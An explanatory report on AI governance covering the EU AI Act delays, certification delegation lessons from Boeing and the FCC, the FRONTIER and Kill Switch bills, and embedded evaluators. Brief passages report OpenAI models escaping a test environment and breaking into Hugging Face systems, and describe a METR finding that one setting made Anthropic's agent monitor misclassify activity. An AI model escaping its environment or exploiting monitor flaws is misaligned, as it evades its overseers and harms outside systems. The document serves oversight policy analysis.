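Both school projects stalled before wide use, so they are evidence that institutional gaps hold up deployment, but not of how much harm the delay prevented. If the systems work, the delay also means that some children who need help go unnoticed.

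### What a maturity score measures

Governance maturity models rate a whole organization rather than a single deployment. An assessor typically checks whether the organization has an AI policy, a list of its systems, trained staff and someone responsible for risk, then rates it on a scale of about five levels. *Beyond Model Readiness* accepts that such ratings can help with planning and budgets. But a ministry may score well overall and still have no specialist to see the children whom a particular system flags.

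Nobody seems to have shown that organizations with higher AI maturity scores cause less harm. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 2000 Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter studied 30 software products from one company and found that more mature development processes produced fewer defects. In 2018 Miranda Lam and colleagues compared privately accredited US hospitals with hospitals that state inspectors reviewed instead. Surgical patients died at the same rate in both groups, 2.4%. Other patients did slightly better in the accredited hospitals, but the difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

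Similar research on AI would have to account for differences in reporting, because a well-run organization probably records more of its incidents than a careless one and so could look worse in the data. Without better evidence, a high maturity score is a poor reason to approve a system's release, though a very low score may still be a good reason to block it, for example if nobody in the organization handles complaints.

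### How a high-risk system gets onto the European market

The EU AI Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for certain uses in eight listed fields, including education, employment and law enforcement. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law.

Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must identify and reduce the risks, check its training data for bias, and keep technical documentation. The software must log its operation, allow a person to oversee it, and have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must also give employers proper instructions and have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing, testing and correcting its products.

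The company then assesses itself, following the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the legal text. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own documentation against the requirements, and checks that it developed the software as documented. If all requirements are met, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the maker's statement that a product meets EU law) and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can later demand the documents, fine the company or order the product off the market.

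Words like "appropriate" don't tell a company how accurate its system must be. Harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A company that follows a standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law, rather than the company having to prove that it complies.

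Standards are voluntary, so a maker of hiring software can lawfully sell it without them, though at greater legal risk. For biometric systems, however, a missing standard can rule out self-assessment, so the maker needs an outside assessor. In a country with neither standards nor assessors, a company may be unable to get even an excellent new system approved.

### Late standards and late inspectors

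The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were so far behind that they asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft in the public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026.

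The first, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. It took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a company organizes its work, so a maker of hiring software could follow it closely and still have no agreed way to measure bias. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates considerably in saying that the standard "changes everything". The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* page.

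Many governments were also late and had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act or the bodies that would assess products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cited these delays and the missing standards as reasons to change the timetable. It also gave the Commission's AI Office more supervisory duties and estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time staff. Existing staff could fill only 15 of those posts.

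### Conditional duties or fixed dates

Under the November 2025 proposal, the Commission would first confirm that companies had enough support to comply. That support could be harmonized standards, common specifications written by the Commission itself, or guidelines. The duties would start 6 or 12 months later, depending on the type of system. The proposal also set latest dates by which the duties would start even without the Commission's confirmation.

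| | Systems in the listed fields | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Commission proposal | 6 months after confirmation, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | 12 months after confirmation, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest |
| Final law | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Lawmakers dropped the condition and kept the latest possible starting dates as fixed dates. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons, and a parliamentary spokesperson gave similar reasons to the legal news service Out-Law. Under the condition, companies would have learned the starting date for the listed fields only six months ahead. But the fixed dates also ruled out an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed on January 1, 2027 that companies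 had enough support, the duties for hiring software would have applied from July 1, five months sooner than they now will.

Industry agreed on the need for delay but not on its form. Niestadt's European Parliament briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reports that telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also wanted to tie the dates to standards and guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, preferred fixed dates. It also complained that the proposal left in place an "outdated" compute threshold for models that pose systemic risk, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

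Civil society groups disputed the need for the delay. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the wider package an "unprecedented attack on digital rights", and the European consumer organization BEUC said that the changes went well beyond targeted adjustments. Critics also objected that the Commission had not done an impact assessment. The Commission replied that the amendments were technical. Niestadt reports that the Commission did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Without an impact assessment, there was no comparable estimate of the harm to the job applicants, pupils and suspects whom these systems are used to evaluate.

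The companies' case is strongest for biometrics, where a new product might have had no lawful route to market. It is weaker for hiring software, whose makers could have assessed themselves against the text of the Act. The Act already allowed the Commission to write common specifications if standards came late. Lawmakers could have kept the 2026 date for self-assessment and promised not to fine companies that had made an honest attempt. That would at least have produced documentation for inspectors.

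The Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement). The final law passed by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release), and came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed fields. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) emphasizes that companies' eventual duties remain largely the same. The Commission had wanted companies to stop registering systems that fall within a listed field but that they judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept a simpler form of that registration, which was a win for civil society.

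### Systems stay on sale while the duties wait

The EU postponed its rules because companies and officials were not ready, while the systems remained on the market. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to these systems in the meantime, as do the AI Act's bans.

Some systems will avoid the Act's assessment well beyond December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) lets a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. If one company launches hiring software in November 2027 and a competitor launches a nearly identical product two months later, only the competitor has to assess its product first. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change, as Orrick notes, but systems that only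 private employers use have no such deadline.

AI products change often, so most will probably lose this exemption before long, though how soon depends on what counts as a significant change. The exemption also gives a company some reason to put off a major improvement, including one that would make the software fairer. By contrast, the 1962 US rule requiring proof that drugs work also covered products already on sale.

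### Giving defenses time to catch up

For some capabilities, readiness depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that developers can't contain a dangerous capability forever, because falling training costs put it within reach of more people. They argued that society should therefore also prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. In 2025, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". Toner thinks it is better to use that time to prepare than to try to stop the spread altogether.

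Suppose a developer builds the first model that can write effective cyberattacks, criminals get one nine months later, and hospitals take 15 months to secure their systems. The hospitals are then exposed for six months. Keeping the first model off the market doesn't shorten this period if the criminals use a competitor's model. Keeping it from the hospitals' security staff may lengthen the period, if they could have used it to find weaknesses. Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first, through Project Glasswing, for this reason.

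A waiting period can fail even when the defense already exists and most of the industry cooperates, as a case from computer security shows. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found that attackers could redirect internet users to fake sites by exploiting a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He helped software companies prepare patches in secret, and they released them together on July 8. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details of the flaw for about a month so that operators had time to install the patches, but other researchers worked it out and the details leaked after 13 days.

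Biology has a more encouraging example. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software used by DNA suppliers often failed to recognize them. Before publishing, they privately told the suppliers and software makers and helped fix the software. The improved software caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work. A regulator could make the release of a new protein-design model conditional on the detection rate and the share of suppliers using the improved software, since it can measure both, but it would still have to decide whether 97% is enough.

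Most social adaptation is harder to measure. Nobody can count the changes needed before schools are ready for a model that writes essays, or before voters are ready for convincing fake videos. People may also adapt only after they encounter the technology. Teachers had little reason to change their assignments before their pupils had ChatGPT. OpenAI has long used this argument for releasing its models gradually. If it is right, a rule that blocks all use until society has adapted could prevent that adaptation. The argument is much weaker for capabilities such as making a biological weapon, because the first misuse could be catastrophic.

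### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement covers development as well as release because an uncontrollable system might do harm before its release. The superintelligence ban bill of 2026, by contrast, would make its prohibition permanent.

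The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. Both have a point. Drug law also forbids the sale of a drug until someone has proved it safe, and few people call that a ban on medicine. But a drug company knows which agency will decide and roughly what evidence it will accept, while the statement doesn't specify who would decide or how safety would be tested.

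Scientific consensus would be hard to establish even if someone were appointed to judge it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. An official would have to decide who counts as an expert, how small a risk they must agree on, and how many may dissent. The United Nations agreed in 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which could summarize expert opinion. But the panel's mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do.

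A deeper problem is that the most convincing test of a control method would need the system that the ban forbids. Researchers can test methods on weaker systems, but a cautious scientist could always say that those systems were too different. If the danger is extinction, the lack of a safe test may be a good reason not to build the system. But a developer could then do everything asked of it and still not get permission.

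Public buy-in is easier to measure, though the results depend on the question asked. The institute's own poll of 2,000 US adults found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. That figure combines people who might accept it later with people who never would. The poll also doesn't measure opinion in the rest of the world, which would share the risk.

### Conditions that nobody can certify

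Genetics had a very similar pair of conditions. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited human embryos until the safety issues had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus". They did not say who would decide when that consensus existed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Most scientists condemned this, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The statement made it easier to condemn him but could not stop him, and nobody has a procedure for declaring its conditions met.

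Even when a condition names who decides whether it has been met, it can amount to a ban if developers have no power to meet it. Since 1976, California has forbidden new nuclear power plants until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of the most radioactive waste permanently. The commission has never been able to make that finding, and nobody has begun a new plant there since. Finland has built an underground repository for this purpose, so the condition is not impossible to meet. But an electricity company can't build a national waste site, however safe its own reactor is, so in practice the rule has been a ban for fifty years.

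In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments that combined DNA from different species, including some planned by Harvard University. The city appointed a panel of residents who did not work in the field. They heard from scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The panel could finish its work because it had a specific question, a known set of experiments and a council that would act on its answer. Whether to allow superintelligence would be a much harder question for such a panel, and no city or country could settle it for everyone else.

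If the law forbids release until someone certifies that a condition has been met, and nobody can, the condition is a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence would have this effect until a government decided who would judge whether its conditions were met and what test they would use, although the legislators who enacted the ban could repeal it. The EU's rules for high-risk AI had the opposite default, so when the standards and inspectors were not ready, the EU delayed the duties and companies kept selling their systems.

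## Who certifies: public agencies and private verifiers

A government with too few inspectors can let others check products, including the companies that make them. The FAA and the FCC have done this for decades, and the EU lets most makers of high-risk AI assess their own systems. A 2026 US bill on frontier AI would license private verifiers rather than models.

### Why agencies delegate and how it goes wrong

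Engineers who understand a new flight control system or AI model mostly work for the company that built it, often for more than a government can pay. Private certifiers can add staff quickly when applications pile up, and applicants cover the cost. According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a Washington digital rights group, outside assessors could have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than a company's own reviewers.

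The conflict of interest returns if the company chooses and pays the outside verifier. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues repeated the measurements in an experiment published in 2013. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

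Companies can also shop for a lenient certifier. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that private garages in New York State passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby. A verifier of frontier AI would have only a few possible clients, so losing one would hurt it far more than losing one driver hurts a garage.

Delegation can also erode the agency's own skill. Staff who only read other people's reports gradually lose the ability to judge them, which makes it hard for the agency to take the work back.

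### Boeing's employees as certifiers

During the 737 MAX program, about 1,500 Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to the Boeing employees. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

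The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, the software could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised this to about 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds, on the reading of a single sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

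Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this result but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

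An international panel of regulators reported in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, so key staff did not understand how powerful the software had become. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. FAA engineers might have missed the design error too, but because the agency had delegated certification work to Boeing, few people outside the company had a real chance to catch it.

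### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but put conditions on it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA has to approve each employee who acts on its behalf. Managers may not interfere with these employees, who can contact FAA staff directly. Before the FAA delegates work on a new and critical design feature, it must review the feature, including assumptions about how pilots will react.

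The results so far are mixed. In February 2024 a committee of experts created by the Act reported that Boeing's new structure gave these employees more independence but still left room for retaliation. A month earlier, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. This was a fault in production rather than design, but the National Transportation Safety Board also blamed ineffective FAA oversight.

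The FAA has at least shown that it can take back certification work it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, with FAA and Boeing staff issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

### Private certifiers for phones and radios

The FCC delegated the certification of radio devices to outside companies instead of the manufacturer's employees. These companies began certifying devices in 2000 and have issued all new certificates since 2015. For some new technologies, they have to consult the FCC before they certify a device. They also retest a sample of what they approve, normally at least 5% a year. The certifying company can withdraw a certificate in the first 30 days, and after that only the FCC can revoke it.

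For years the FCC judged test laboratories much more on their competence than on their ownership. In November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from the Chinese company Huawei on national security grounds, but Huawei's own test laboratory kept its FCC recognition until the spring of 2024.

In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories and certification bodies controlled by companies or governments on US security lists. A 10% stake held by one of these entities disqualifies a laboratory or certification body, and each must disclose every owner with 5% or more. That September the agency began proceedings to remove seven laboratories that it linked to the Chinese government. It also proposed to exclude every laboratory in China and other "foreign adversary" countries, and it pursued that wider ban in 2026. The FCC estimates that laboratories in China test about three-quarters of the electronics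 sold in the United States, so delegating the testing had made the agency dependent on a country it did not trust.

Who owns the verifier should matter even more for AI than for phones. Testing a phone teaches a laboratory how the device transmits, but testing an AI model might teach a verifier how to steal its weights or get around its safeguards.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifier

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew their *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it. The bill's monetary thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

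| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time each new model comes out, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
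| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

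Verifiers can reach opposite decisions about the same model because nobody can measure the probability of a disaster well. Suppose two verifiers both value a model's benefits at $100 billion. One puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 5%, which gives an expected loss of $50 billion, so on a simple comparison the model passes. The other puts the chance at 15%, which gives an expected loss of $150 billion, and has to fail it. A developer therefore has an incentive to hire the more optimistic verifier. The judgment is also largely political. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that verifiers should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation.

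To get a license, a verifier submits its methods to a new under secretary of commerce, who must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. The verifier can lose its license if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

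None of this is a release gate in the usual sense. A very large developer could launch a new model between two reports, and even a highly critical report would not block the launch by itself. A large developer needs a current registration to operate, but registering takes a form and a fee. The penalty for operating without a registration is $10,000 a day.

The verification duty also depends on whether verifiers are ready. It begins one year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier with the capacity to take on a client. If no verifier qualifies, the duty never takes effect and developers can continue as before.

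The under secretary may raise the bill's compute and money thresholds but not lower them. Raising the money thresholds makes sense as prices rise, but the compute threshold may have to go down as training methods improve.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, which lists no later action. The bill has the same January 2027 deadline as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override the closely related parts of state laws such as SB 53, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

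### Emergency orders

The bill gives the secretary of commerce the power to stop a model. If a verifier decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as one involving a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The secretary can also act without a referral and restrict training and internal use as well as release.

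A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must then rule within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

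A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. If the secretary lets a provisional order expire, the developer might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. This gives the secretary considerable power, though 45 days is short compared with most drug reviews.

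If the secretary does nothing, the model returns to the market, whereas an unapproved drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The government would have to prove every 90 days that the model is dangerous. That is a fair burden for an emergency power, but such a power is a weak substitute for requiring the developer to prove the model is safe.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different emergency law, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the same week. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House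 lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model's operations and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from slowing a model down to a full shutdown, and a company that disobeyed a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

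The FRONTIER Act sets out hearings, time limits and court review in detail, but doesn't expressly require a developer to build an off switch. The Kill Switch Act does require one, as SB 1047 would have. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act would work on a model whose weights have been published.

Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the Act's section on emergency orders. Neither bill has become law.

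### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Without a federal law, outside checking depends on what developers allow. Until 2026 most evaluators tested a model through an external connection before its release, so they learned little about how the developer used it internally. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR considered the flaw very hard to notice without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

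METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The current arrangements are larger than earlier ones. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

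METR has already worked under these terms. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. This shows that an embedded evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions, although readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

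Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also recommend that serious unresolved concerns go to the developer's board, and eventually to a government body. They suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join one of the developer's competitors. US law already bars some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work at the banks they supervised.

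Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but those examiners have legal powers and a bank can't remove them. An AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement, and Charnock and colleagues note that exit clauses could even let it withdraw before the findings come out.

### What the states can verify

SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but doesn't require anyone to check that they do. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

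In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which advises on making the law work. The paper defends the law's basic approach, which lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, such as which companies it covers, how detailed the safety plans must be and how officials sort incident reports.

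One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. One of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the relevant expertise, though they don't discredit the advice. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers often share social circles and ideas about risk, so they may overlook the same things even when no money changes hands.

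California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organizations earn a state designation as verifiers by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to hire them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Illinois will go further by requiring annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot program and, as an incentive, let companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That may attract companies, but it also rewards them for finding a verifier who will pass them. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

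### Which safeguards the AI schemes include

| Safeguard | Precedent | FRONTIER Act | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency reviews new and critical features itself | FAA since 2020 | Not required | No agency takes part |
| Someone repeats a share of the checks | FCC's certification bodies | The under secretary may order it | Not required |
| Rules on who owns or funds the checker | FCC since 2025 | Independence from the AI industry, but no rule on foreign owners | Up to the parties |
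| Legal protection of the checker's staff from pressure | FAA since 2020 | None | Up to the parties |
| An official can stop the product | FAA and FCC | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No |

The FRONTIER Act improves on the old Boeing arrangement in one important way, because its verifiers would not be the developer's employees and would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Much of what went wrong with MCAS involved facts that people inside Boeing knew and the FAA didn't. The bill also gives verifiers a right to unredacted records and requires them to disclose any limits on their access.

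The bill's biggest weakness is how verifiers are chosen. The developer would pick and pay its own verifier, and nothing in the bill limits how often it could switch. Aviation and radio regulation haven't solved this problem either, but the Gujarat experiment suggests a solution. The Commerce Department could collect fees from the very large developers, assign verifiers at random and have a second team repeat some of the work. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate payment from evaluation, through a common fund. With so few qualified verifiers, random assignment might sometimes send a poorly matched team, but the department could limit the draw to teams with the right skills.

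The department would also need skilled staff of its own. Under the bill, the under secretary has to judge whether each verifier's methods are adequate, and the secretary may have to decide within weeks whether to suspend a model that earns billions of dollars. The bill allows expert panels to advise on licenses, but it doesn't require the government to test any model itself. If officials learn about frontier models only from verifiers' reports, they will rely on those reports much as FAA staff relied on Boeing's paperwork on MCAS.

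## The US review of frontier models in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and stated that it should not be read as a licensing scheme. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models so broadly that the company switched them off for everyone. OpenAI then delayed the public launch of its next model until the government gave what the company called a green light. No American law requires permission to release a model, but neither company went ahead without it that summer.

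### From Mythos to a shelved order

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large financial firms to an urgent meeting, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

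The technology industry and parts of the White House resisted, and officials drafted a voluntary review instead. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on May 21, but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the version Trump signed in June gives it up to 30. David Sacks, who had left as the White House's AI czar in March, dropped his opposition after this change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). He argued that developers could comply with a 30-day review without delaying launches.

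### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Much of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) concerns defense. Section 2 directs agencies to secure government computers and creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 4 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 covers the review of models and gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design it.

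Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Coverage therefore depends only on cyber capabilities, not on training compute or other dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

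The voluntary framework in section 3(b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government.

The 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they can remain the only users. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that many press accounts misread the clause as a 30-day review before public release. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner". If a developer gave the NSA a model on September 1, its partners could have it on October 1, and the public could get it a week later, a year later or never. A model that the developer used only internally might never enter the review.

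Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But Section 5 leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if its review took longer than 30 days.

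The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark will have. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies that had to design the review, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

### Eighteen days without Fable

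Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

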